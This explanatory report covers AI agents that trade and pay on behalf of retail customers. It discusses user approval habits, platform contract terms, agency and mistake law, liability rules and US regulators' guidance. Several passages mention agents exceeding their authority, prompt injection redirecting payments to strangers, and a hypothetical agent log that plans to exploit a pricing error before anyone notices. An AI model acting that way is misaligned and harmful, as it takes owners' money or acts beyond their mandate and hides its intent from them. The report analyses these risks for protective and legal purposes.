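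In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), first-time users of agents were unsure how to word their prompts and learned what the agents could do mainly from the results. Results are a poor guide in trading, because a badly written mandate can make money for weeks by luck. Participants also tended to praise the agents even when a task had failed, perhaps because the agents were new to them.

### Permission screens and people outside software

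People often skip permission screens. In 2012, when Android phones listed an app's permissions before the user installed it, Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list. Of the people they surveyed, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

A plainer screen might help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested one on 113 US residents who did not work in software. This is the closest experiment so far to a retail customer using an agent, although the assistant was simulated and no real money was involved. Each participant supervised the assistant through one day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

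One group approved or refused each action. For another, a model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 unrequested ones. The last group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
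|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved $12 travel insurance when asked | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Approved the $25 lounge pass when asked | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |

The people who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They had said beforehand that the assistant should never take 56 of these actions, but they approved 24 of those 56 anyway.

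In Yan's study, participants with rules saw about 40% fewer prompts than those who had to approve every action, and were more lenient. Supporters of bounded autonomy hope that owners who see fewer prompts will read them more carefully. Yan's data don't show why participants with rules were more lenient, but having written rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risky actions. All three groups reported feeling highly in control of the assistant, so an owner's confidence is not good evidence that the settings work.

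The comparison has some weaknesses. Yan recruited extra people for the group with rules after random assignment ended, although the result was similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, that group differed reliably only from the people who approved everything. The blocking rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because more than a third of the assistant's actions were unrequested, and owners have much less reason to stay alert when an agent oversteps once in several hundred orders.

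### Approval habits among programmers

The most detailed published figures on approval habits come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were harmful.

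An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An agent that proposed a trade every five minutes would reach its 51st prompt after a little over four hours, though the gaps between prompts might make them less tiring.

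The testers were not working on their own projects, and may have assumed that nothing could do real damage in a test environment. People protecting their own savings would presumably refuse more often. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that approval fatigue is real, but points out that the check would have let 11% through.

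Many users stop approving individual actions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong. It cautions that manual approval is the default, so part of the change may be users adjusting the product to suit themselves (report reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

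Intervening when something goes wrong is a sensible way to supervise code, because a programmer can often restore the previous version. It works badly for orders that fill in about a second, and worse for crypto transfers. An owner who supervises a trading agent this way can stop the next bad order, but usually notices the problem too late to stop the order that caused them to look.

Besides fatigue, another problem is that some prompts omit what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to send 52 million tokens would have the same defect if it didn't show their value in dollars.

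Most of these users write software, which limits what their habits reveal about beginners. Programming knowledge helps someone judge a shell command, but is much less useful for deciding whether to buy a share. A beginner might judge a clearly worded order about as well as a programmer would, but do worse with a request to widen an API key's permissions. Fatigue probably affects both groups. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners monitored agents more or less closely depending on the risk, their trust in the agent, the time they had and how tired they were. None of these factors is specific to programmers, but beginners lack the ability to work out afterwards what the agent did.

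*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) describes technically trained people giving AI detailed, prescriptive instructions. It suggests that people without that training might write informal instructions instead, or avoid delegating at all.

In one study, computer science students said they wanted more control over some of an agent's actions than others. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rate each on five-point scales. The students were content to let the agent search files and plan a schedule. For sending an email to a professor, their average wish for approval was 4.65 and their trust fell to 3.10. Checking a final assignment for submission had higher stakes but worried them less, apparently because they could verify the result. Students also regretted letting the agent act without a preview, even when they rated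 the outcome a success.

By that logic, owners should want to be asked before a payment to a stranger more than before a share purchase, which they can see in the account and reverse at a cost. But the students were stating a preference after five tasks, and Yan's participants showed how easily people approve things they had said they didn't want.

### Surveys of willingness to let AI manage money

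The most widely reported survey on this subject comes from CoinGecko, a website that tracks crypto prices. For *1 in 7 Willing to Trust AI With Entire Crypto Portfolio*, Lim drew on 2,632 people's answers to an anonymous questionnaire that ran from 20 February to 10 March 2025. Of these people, 87.1% said they would put an agent in charge of at least 10% of their crypto, 35.9% at least 60%, and 14.5% all of it.

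The same people were much less positive about trust. When asked whether AI agents could be trusted to access and manage people's crypto wallets, 34.5% agreed, 37.5% disagreed and 27.9% were neutral. Even if everyone who agreed or was neutral was also willing to hand over money, they would make up only 62.5% of respondents. At least another 24.6% of respondents, or about two-thirds of those who disagreed, must have been willing to hand over money even though they did not trust agents with wallets.

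This is not necessarily irrational, since someone can treat a tenth of a small portfolio as a bet, and almost half the respondents expected AI to outperform human traders often or always. The questions also differ, since one is about the respondent's own portfolio and the other is about people's wallets in general. A person might accept an agent that trades inside an exchange account but not one that can access a wallet. Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Trading and Investing* (2025) concluded that curiosity outweighed caution for most participants. That fits the numbers, but the survey did not ask for reasons.

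CoinGecko's respondents are a poor guide to the general public. About half described themselves as long-term crypto investors and a quarter as traders. In another article on the same survey, CoinGecko reports that 46.9% were optimistic about crypto AI products and 24.1% pessimistic. CoinGecko has a commercial interest in enthusiasm for crypto, and Lim calls the results "indicative only". The survey also predates OpenClaw and Robinhood's agents, so few respondents can have had much experience of what they were agreeing to.

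People seem far more cautious about depositing actual money. Only about 0.7% of Robinhood's customers had opened an agentic account by the autumn of 2026, and those accounts held a tiny share of the platform's money. CoinGecko surveyed different people, and many Robinhood customers had only recently gained access to an agent inside the app, so the gap between the survey and Robinhood's figures doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. But using an agent takes more commitment than saying yes in a survey, because an owner has to open an account, move money into it and decide what to ask for.

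A question about letting AI "manage" money also combines things people may want to separate. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of everyday life and work, made different choices about how much work an agent should do and who should make the important decisions. Some of their choices depended on whether they valued taking part in the activity. A person who enjoys choosing shares might delegate only the monthly rebalancing, and a survey answer given only as a percentage would not show this.

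### Can good defaults make up for limited understanding?

Product designers can reasonably argue that owners don't need to understand an agent in detail if its controls are good, and some research on home automation supports them. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes with AutoTap, which lets them state what should always be true and works out the rules itself. The trading equivalent would be to enter "never more than 20% in one share" and let ordinary software enforce it. When DXRG's sliders conflicted with owners' written instructions, the sliders generally controlled the agents more reliably.

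Better wording helps less reliably. Zancanaro and colleagues (2022) found some evidence that explaining how rules run helps people identify the wrong ones, and that using "when" for events and "while" for states helps people tell them apart. But *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, a study of 85 non-programmers, found that participants preferred "when" to "if", though it did not seem to help them separate events from states any better. Structured controls do not help every user either. An abstract in the National Science Foundation's public repository describes a survey in which 447 people tried to write policies for a smart home. More than 90% wrote a suitable policy in some scenarios, but nobody did in others.

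A default also has to suit people who want different things. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) used imagined situations to study how people would set an assistant's permissions. According to the summary in *PrivacySIM* (2026), the 203 US participants differed widely from one another, and the same person would share a piece of data with one app but not another. Those decisions concerned privacy, and people may agree more about theft. Blocking new recipients by default would suit nearly every customer, because hardly anyone wants an agent to send their savings to an unknown address, but no default can settle how much of a portfolio each customer should risk on one share.

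Users can also undo a protective default. Claude Code asked for approval by default, yet by the summer of 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These users mostly did so to avoid interruptions. An owner is more likely to keep a cap they never reach than a prompt before every order, because the cap doesn't interrupt them.

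Yan's results suggest that "ask" is a weak default for spending because it only postpones the decision, whereas a rule such as "no more than $200 a week, and only in these ten shares" makes it in advance. Yan proposes that before people choose "ask", interfaces show them examples of actions that would need their approval and estimate how often they would be prompted. Interfaces could also turn repeated approvals into narrower rules that the user confirms. Another proposal, a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action, could suit crypto payments, but only if the user is awake to respond.

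Owners may also pay more attention to a plan than to a single order. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject many of those plans because they want a better one, not because they have spotted a danger, but the rejections do show that people read plans and form opinions about them. A broker could therefore show the owner, before starting an order to buy $50 of a share "whenever it falls 3%", that the order permits up to 78 purchases and $3,900 of spending in a day. Most owners would notice that, even if they didn't know the difference between an event and a state.

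A broker or university could test this with a few hundred customers who have never programmed. Each would receive a goal and a small balance of real money, write instructions for the agent, set its limits, and then predict what it would do in a dozen market situations. Half would see a preview of the agent's plan before making their predictions. The researchers could count the wrong predictions in each group, and include one order that breaks the customer's instructions to see who approves it.

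## Contracts and private law: who bears the loss

Customers bear nearly all the losses under the contracts they accept, whether or not they understand their agents. They have a few ways to get money back under contract, negligence and payments law, and these depend more on how the money left the account than on what the agent did wrong.

### What the user agrees to

Robinhood tells customers who connect an outside agent that "all investment decisions are yours". This is meant to rule out the argument that the agent, not the customer, chose the trade. Customers also "assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents", and the risks Robinhood lists include an agent misinterpreting its instructions. Robinhood warns that agents may be hard to monitor or stop in real time, yet it makes the customer responsible for monitoring them.

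Robinhood says its support team's reviews of agents' actions will help resolve disputes, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. But under these terms, proving that the agent ignored an instruction would not by itself entitle the customer to a refund.

Binance uses almost the same words as Robinhood and says it is "not responsible for losses resulting from agent-generated decisions". The user alone must supervise the agent, choose its permissions and check what it does. This disclaimer is easier to defend when the agent comes from another company, since Binance can't see its reasoning. But Binance also sells its own assistant, Ai Pro, at a regular price of $29.99 a month, and accepts no responsibility for the results of Ai Pro's trades either. Customers must also cover Binance's liability for AI tools that they or a third party configured.

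Cobo (2026) goes further in the terms for its crypto wallet. The user approves a "pact" that sets out the agent's task and limits, and everything the agent then does counts as the user's own act, "whether or not those actions were individually anticipated or intended". If a pact allows payments of up to $2,000 to any address and a prompt injection makes the agent send $2,000 to a thief, Cobo owes nothing because the payment was within the pact.

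Even when a payment breaks the pact, the user may bear the loss. Cobo accepts liability only for certain failures that prevent the signing of an approved transaction, and for its own deliberate, unauthorised actions. If its policy engine failed to enforce a $200 limit, that would seem to be neither. Where Cobo is liable, it pays at most the fees it received from the user in the previous 12 months, so someone who paid $60 could recover no more than $60. The terms make exceptions for fraud, wilful misconduct and any liability the law doesn't allow Cobo to exclude. Disputes go to a single arbitrator in Hong Kong, and users give up the right to join a class action, so hardly anyone would pursue a claim for $2,000.

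Developers of the underlying models also protect themselves. An archived version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* makes users responsible for all "Actions" that they direct Claude to take. *Prohibition on Securities and Financial Advice Reliance*, on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes another Anthropic clause that bars users from relying on those actions to buy or sell securities. Robinhood gives customers instructions for connecting Claude to a brokerage account so that it can trade securities. If the clause still applies, a customer who makes even one trade this way may break Anthropic's terms.

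OpenAI's terms are similar. According to ConductAtlas, they limit the company's liability to the last 12 months' payments or $100. ConductAtlas also reports that since 30 September 2026, users of OpenAI's autonomous agents, called Dots, have had to give clear instructions, set suitable limits and monitor the agents, and are liable for the agents' transactions. The research on home automation showed that giving clear instructions is harder than it sounds. Loyal Agents, a project that compares such terms, points out that a company building an agent on someone else's model could accept duties to its customers that the model's developer refuses. None of the terms described here include such duties.

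EU and UK courts can strike out unfair terms in consumer contracts, and US courts can refuse to apply terms they find unconscionable, though they do so less readily. A customer may also have a stronger claim based on what the company promised than on the agent's poor judgment. Binance states near the top of its guide that the user confirms every trade and transfer first. If an agent traded without asking, the customer could argue that Binance had broken this promise or misled its users. Klungness and Rosenthal warn companies in *The Rise (and Risks) of AI Agents in Crypto* that false claims about an agent's reliability or abilities can breach US consumer protection law.

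### Why software is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Suppose you send a friend to buy a bicycle for up to $200 and he agrees to pay $2,000. If the seller had no reason to think you had authorized him to spend that much, the deal may not bind you, and the seller can sue your friend. If the deal does bind you, you can claim the extra $1,800 from your friend because he disobeyed you.

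Neither remedy works with software, because it has no legal personality and so cannot own anything or be sued. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, an owner whose agent spends too much is like someone whose machine malfunctioned, even if nobody could have predicted it. Cobo's terms call the user a "principal" and the software an "electronic agent", but deny that the software has legal personality. The user therefore takes on a principal's obligations, but no one owes the user an agent's duties.

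A contract can divide losses between a customer and a broker, but it cannot make the customer guilty of a crime. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, therefore read too much into Robinhood's clause on risk when they suggest that it makes the user responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violations by the AI. They also note that offences such as market manipulation depend on someone's state of mind, and that it is unclear whose mind counts when an agent makes the decision.

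### Contracts that no person has read

An agent's purchase can bind its owner even if no human on either side knew about it. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, provides for this. Suppose an owner wants two months of a data feed at $100 a month, but the agent orders 20 months and the seller's software accepts. The owner now has a contract for $2,000. UETA was written with preset programs in mind, but its comments note that courts could extend the definition of an electronic agent to software that acts autonomously.

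Section 10 protects someone who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's software. If the owner had personally typed 20 instead of 2 on the seller's website, and the site offered no chance to correct the number, the owner could cancel by promptly notifying the seller and returning what it had supplied, provided the owner had not benefited from it. The seller cannot remove this right by contract. But the error must be the individual's own, so this protection does not clearly help an owner whose agent typed the wrong number.

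The legal position is less clear when the agent is inside a broker's app. A customer who tells it to spend $2,000 instead of $200 has arguably made an error in dealing with the broker's software. If the app then showed an approval prompt, the broker could argue that the customer had a chance to correct the figure. The customer has a stronger argument if there was no prompt, though less so if the customer had switched prompts off. Section 10 might not apply to the trade at all, because UETA leaves securities transfers and bank payments largely to other laws.

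If section 10 does not apply, the ordinary law of mistake governs. US courts can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a basic assumption and the other had reason to know it, unless the mistaken side had accepted that risk. A trader who tricks an agent into paying $10 for a $1 token knows about the mistake, but the victim will have difficulty finding him.

### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known ruling on mistakes between trading programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a crypto exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that one of B2C2's directors had mainly designed. In April 2017, after a password change, an oversight by Quoine cut the exchange off from outside price data. The exchange's software wrongly classified some customers who had borrowed money as short of collateral and began buying ether on their behalf to close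 their positions.

Few others were selling, so B2C2's program offered ether at 10 bitcoin each, a fallback price its designer had set for times when the market was nearly empty. This was roughly 250 times the usual price of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for some 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew it. A program has no knowledge in the legal sense, so four of the five judges asked whether the programmer, at any time from writing the program until the trade, had known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the offer and had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had not, so Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. The fifth judge, Lord Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades,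 and would have allowed Quoine to undo them.

The majority's test suits software that does exactly what a programmer told it to do. Suppose instead that a beginner tells an agent to "sell my ether at the best price you can get", and the language model sets an asking price of 10 bitcoin that no person chose. If a court asks what the user was thinking, it will find that the user had no price in mind. The user then keeps the windfall, and the users who give the vaguest instructions get the most protection. If the court looks at the model's developer, it will find that the developer knew nothing about the trade.

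The agent's log might contain a note that the price was an obvious error and that the agent should sell before anyone noticed. If a human agent had written this, the law would normally treat the principal as knowing it. It is unclear whether a court would do the same with software, and the reasons language models write down are an imperfect record of why they acted. Lord Mance's approach avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what anyone thought beforehand.

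In 2024, the UN's trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting that offers a similar solution. If a party's system takes an action that the party could not reasonably have expected, the other party generally cannot rely on that action if it knew or should have known that the action was unexpected. This rule takes effect only in countries that enact it, and a Singapore judgment does not bind courts elsewhere.

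### Negligence and defective products

Klungness and Rosenthal describe two kinds of claim that a user might bring against the company that built or ran the agent. In a negligence claim, the user argues that the company took too little care in deploying or managing the service. In a product liability claim, the user argues that the design was faulty, the warnings were inadequate or the company breached guarantees that the law implies into a sale. Klungness and Rosenthal advise companies to reduce the risk from such claims with disclaimers and limits on liability, as Robinhood, Binance and Cobo have done.

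The facts would sometimes support a claim of negligence. For example, Bankr's developers dropped a known safeguard when they rewrote their software, and an expert could explain to a court how a careful developer would have avoided that. The greater obstacle is the economic loss rule, under which most US states restrict negligence and product claims when the only loss is money. A user whose agent wastes $2,000 therefore usually has no product claim, whereas someone whose phone battery burns down their house does. The rule has exceptions, including some claims against professional advisers and some over careless false statements.

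A Canadian case shows how such a statement can lead to compensation. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling might help a customer whose broker's agent misstated a fee, but it would help much less if a customer's agent simply picked a bad share.

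The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless, only that a defect caused the damage. But it covers only death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of personal data files, and its preamble states that purely financial loss does not by itself create liability. The directive therefore does not cover savings that an agent sends to a stranger or loses in trades. It also exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

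That exclusion may have a gap if a defective agent deletes the only copy of a private key. The directive compensates material losses that result from the destruction of data, and a claimant could argue that these include the crypto that nobody can now move. Courts have yet to decide this. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

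No public court ruling or settlement appears to cover a retail user's losses from a language-model trading agent. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell expect developers, platforms and users to dispute responsibility, perhaps for years. Arbitration clauses will keep many of those disputes out of court, and companies can settle privately. Bankr promised to reimburse the owners of 14 breached wallets, but it did so voluntarily, so the promise sets no legal precedent.

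### The same $2,000, sent four ways

Suppose an agent wrongly sends $2,000 of its owner's money, either through its own mistake or because it followed an instruction that a stranger planted. The table gives the likely position of a US consumer in each case, with ordinary theft of the owner's login or key for comparison.

| How the money left | Agent's own mistake | Stranger manipulates the agent | Stranger steals the login or key |
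|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Owner owes $2,000, less any refund from the seller | Disputed; owner may owe at most $50. Full refund possible if nothing arrives | Owner owes at most $50 |
| Bank transfer | Nothing from the bank; possible claim against the recipient | Disputed; the bank may refuse | Bank refunds most or all of it if the owner reports promptly |
| Brokerage order | Owner keeps the shares and can sell them | Same, but the shares may be worth far less than $2,000 | Broker may have to restore what the thief sold or moved |
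| Self-held wallet | Only what the recipient returns | Only what the owner can recover from the thief | Only what the owner can recover from the thief |

US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit does not apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, and someone given a card for one purpose often has apparent authority for others. In *Martin v American Express* (1978), a man had lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama court held the cardholder liable for it. His spoken limit resembled an instruction in an AI agent's prompt, because nothing in the payment system enforced it.

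Robinhood's card contract follows the same principle. Coastal Community Bank's *Robinhood Gold Visa Cardholder Agreement* (2025) requires the customer to pay for transactions by people they authorised, even when those people exceed their authority. The clause refers to people, but a court would probably treat an agent's purchase as one the owner made using a tool. So if the agent orders ten hotel nights instead of one, the owner depends on the hotel's cancellation policy for a refund.

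The owner has a better argument when a stranger planted the instruction. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* page makes customers responsible for transactions "pursuant to such instructions", meaning instructions they gave the agent, and one hidden in a web page did not come from them. But Robinhood also makes them "solely responsible for each transaction", and the bank can reply that the agent had permission to use the card. If the stranger posed as a shop and delivered nothing, the owner can avoid this argument by disputing the charge as a billing error, which is allowed even for authorised purchases. The owner must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge.

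Robinhood requires a monthly limit if the owner doesn't approve each purchase, so with a limit of $500 the agent could not have spent $2,000. The cardholder agreement sends most disputes to arbitration, but a customer can reject that clause by post within 30 days of opening the account. Even without doing so, the customer can bring an individual claim in a small-claims court, where $2,000 is within the usual limit.

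Regulation E governs most electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. If you give your nephew your card and PIN to withdraw $200 and he takes $2,000, you bear the whole loss.

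A court could treat an agent that has the owner's banking login as a tool, in which case the owner made the transfer, or compare it to a person the owner gave access to, in which case the exclusion for such people applies. Either way, the owner bears the loss from a mistake that involves no fraud. An owner who stops trusting an agent should therefore tell the bank as well as disconnect the software.

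Prompt injection fits these rules badly. The owner can argue that the stranger, who had no authority, started the transfer through the agent. The bank can answer that the owner's own software sent the money, which makes the case more like a fraudster persuading a customer to pay him. Regulation E generally doesn't cover those payments. The owner's reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, since no person with authority over the account wanted the payment, but a bank has good reason to contest it. If the stranger instead steals the login and makes the transfer himself, the owner normally loses no more than $50, provided they report the theft within two business days of discovering it. The limit rises if they report it later, but not because they were careless. Robinhood's *How long do I have to file a spending account dispute?* gives customers 60 days from the monthly statement to file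 a dispute and avoid possible responsibility. Wire transfers fall under different rules, which are less generous to the customer.

Regulation E does not cover transfers mainly for buying or selling securities through a regulated broker. An owner whose agent buys $2,000 of the wrong stock still has the stock and might sell it the next day for $1,900. If a stranger tricked the agent into spending that $2,000 on a thinly traded stock at ten times its fair price, the owner would get back about $200. Exchanges can cancel some trades at clearly erroneous prices, but not a trade made at the market price just because it was a bad choice. For crypto that Robinhood holds, Robinhood's *Crypto Customer Agreement* puts the risk of giving a third party access solely on the customer.

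The owner of a self-held wallet has no bank or broker to ask for the money back, but can still ask the recipient. The owner may have a legal right to it, because US law generally requires people to return a payment they received by mistake. If the agent sent a supplier $2,000 instead of $200, the supplier would owe $1,800. The same claim is available after a mistaken bank transfer. But a recipient who spent the money in good faith may have a defence, and a claim against an anonymous blockchain address is usually worthless.

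### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply

Legal scholars often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost, an idea associated with the American judge and scholar Guido Calabresi. For many trading losses, this is the user, who decides how much to put in the account. Only the user knows what the money is for and how much of it they can afford to lose. Miczulski, in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, notes that Robinhood does not control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. Chepkova points out that Binance's customers choose the application, its permissions and how much money it can access.

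Refunds for bad trades would also encourage recklessness. Suppose an agent makes a bet with an equal chance of winning or losing $2,000. An owner who bears the losses gains nothing on average, but an owner whose broker refunds every loss gains an average of $1,000. Brokers would then have to decide which losses came from mistakes and which from bad luck, and customers would have a strong incentive to blame their losses on mistakes.

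The argument is weaker for payments and faulty controls. A user cannot inspect a platform's hidden prompt, notice that developers have dropped a safeguard, or test whether a spending limit works. A platform can fix such a problem once for everybody. In an invented example, a company with 200,000 customers spends $500,000, or $2.50 per customer, to build a check on payments to new recipients. If the check saves one customer in 500 from losing $2,000, it is worth $4 per customer. If each customer instead spent an hour guarding against the same loss, with their time valued at $20 an hour, the effort would cost more than the $4 it saved. The platform's cost per customer also falls as it gains customers, while the cost of each customer's time stays the same.

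Credit cards are a useful precedent. In 1970 Congress capped cardholders' liability for unauthorized charges at $50, although cardholders were best able to look after their cards. Because issuers bore most of the losses from fraud, they had a reason to invest in detecting it, and they could spread the remaining losses over all their customers. A similar rule for agents would make careful users pay for some of the losses of careless ones, and it might put a small company that offers a free wallet out of business.

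The case for leaving a loss with the user is strongest when the loss comes from a bad trade made under a mandate the user wrote and within limits the user chose. The case is much weaker when a prompt injection makes the agent send money to a new recipient, because a platform can easily block such payments by default. It is weakest when a hard limit fails. Cobo's terms appear to leave the user with that loss too, though only Cobo can test and repair the software that enforces the limit.

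## Regulators' documents: what platforms and developers must do

Brokers cannot use a contract to escape the duties that securities law imposes on them. In the United States, a clause waiving a broker's compliance with the Securities Exchange Act is void, even if the customer has agreed to "assume all risk". But the duties depend on what the broker does for the customer, and US regulators have not yet decided how to classify a platform on which an agent chooses the trades.

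### Orders, advice and management

Securities law treats a firm differently depending on whether it carries out a customer's orders, recommends trades or makes the decisions itself.

| What the firm does | Main duties in the US | Main duties in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out orders | Seek the best terms available, supervise its business, keep records | Similar, plus a check that the customer understands complex products |
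| Recommends trades | A broker must act in a retail customer's best interest; an adviser owes a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty | Check that each recommendation suits the customer |
| Decides on trades | Usually an adviser's fiduciary duty | Check that the service and its trades suit the customer, and report regularly |

An agent inside a broker's app can move through all three rows in a day. In the morning, the customer tells it to buy $50 of a share whenever the price falls 3%. The customer has chosen the share and the rule, so the broker does little more than carry out an order. At noon, the customer asks for ideas, the agent suggests $200 of Ford stock, and the customer approves. The same suggestion from a human employee would be a recommendation, because US regulators consider whether a customer would reasonably take a message as a call to act and how closely it is tailored to that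 customer. In the evening, the customer turns approvals off and types "find opportunities overnight". The agent now decides what to buy, as a portfolio manager would.

The category matters a great deal if the agent trades too much. According to the law firm Debevoise's guide *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), Regulation Best Interest, the US rule on brokers' recommendations, requires a broker to consider costs, the customer's circumstances and the reasonably available alternatives. The rule also covers a series of recommended trades that are reasonable one by one but excessive together. In disciplinary cases, yearly costs above 20% of an account's average value are a common sign of excessive trading. The agent that paid 1% on each of 100 trades lost 63% of its starting balance to costs. A broker that had recommended those trades would have to justify them, while one that only carried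 them out probably would not.

Anyone in the business of giving paid advice on securities normally has to register as an investment adviser. Brokers are exempt if the advice is only incidental to their brokerage work and they receive no special payment for it. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, said that unlimited discretion over a customer's account is not incidental. A broker whose in-app agent trades without approval may therefore need to register as an adviser, if the agent's decisions count as the broker's own. It is not very convincing for a broker to argue that the customer made the decisions with a tool, or that another company built the model, when the broker put the agent in its app, gave it its tools and charges customers to run it.

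When a customer uses an outside agent, the broker may see only the orders and not the conversation that led to them, so it is hard to say that the broker recommended anything. The agent's developer may also be regulated. US law defines a broker as someone in the business of "effecting securities transactions for the account of others", and Debevoise warns that this could include the developer of a tool for placing other people's trades. A tool that gives investment advice could also trigger the registration rules for advisers. The developer of a general chatbot can argue that it sells the same subscription to people who use it for unrelated tasks. That argument is much weaker for a start-up that sells an agent specifically for picking shares.

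A customer may therefore receive what looks like personal investment advice when no one owes them an adviser's duties. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, think the SEC may decide who the adviser is case by case, through enforcement.

A broker that only carries out orders still has binding duties. An SEC rule from 2010 requires brokers with access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like errors. It applies whether a person or a language model chose the order. The rule mainly protects the market and the broker's finances, so if an agent misreads "whenever" in an instruction and buys $50 of the same share 78 times, its orders would probably pass every check.

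### What US regulators have published

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, writes binding rules for its members and can fine or expel them. It has no such power over AI developers because they are not members. Brokers read FINRA's annual oversight reports closely to see what its examiners care about, but the reports are not rules.

FINRA's 2026 report, released on 9 December 2025, was its first to discuss AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The chapter on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, lists risks that include agents exceeding the authority a user meant to give them and chains of reasoning that nobody can trace afterwards. FINRA says firms "may wish to consider" how to track agents' actions, where to require human oversight and how to restrict what agents do. These suggestions are not binding, but FINRA also restates older rules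 that are, such as Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026), Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, described six types of agent that FINRA's members were beginning to explore. One type, the trade execution agent, analyses the market, devises strategies and carries out transactions. Ruppert said his observations created no new requirements or interpretations of existing ones. The document came out before Robinhood opened accounts to outside agents, and it is about agents that firms use, so it does not settle what a broker owes a customer who uses their own agent.

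FINRA became more specific on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA's 2027 report again made suggestions, including that agents should have no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts, that firms should keep detailed logs, and that someone should have clear authority to shut an agent down. These suggestions seem to concern firms' own agents, although retail customers' agents already place trades every day with far less supervision than a broker could provide. One reason for the difference is that a broker's agent might reach thousands of accounts, while a customer's agent can usually trade in only one. The owner of that account can still lose money.

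In a May 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea that AI requires an entirely new regulatory regime. He said the SEC would not dictate which models firms use, and that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". The speech is not binding, and Atkins noted that he was speaking only for himself. His principle works well for an agent that a broker puts in its own app. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that it is much less clear for an outside agent. In that case the broker provides the account, a developer provides the model and the customer connects them, so any of the three might have "deployed" the tool.

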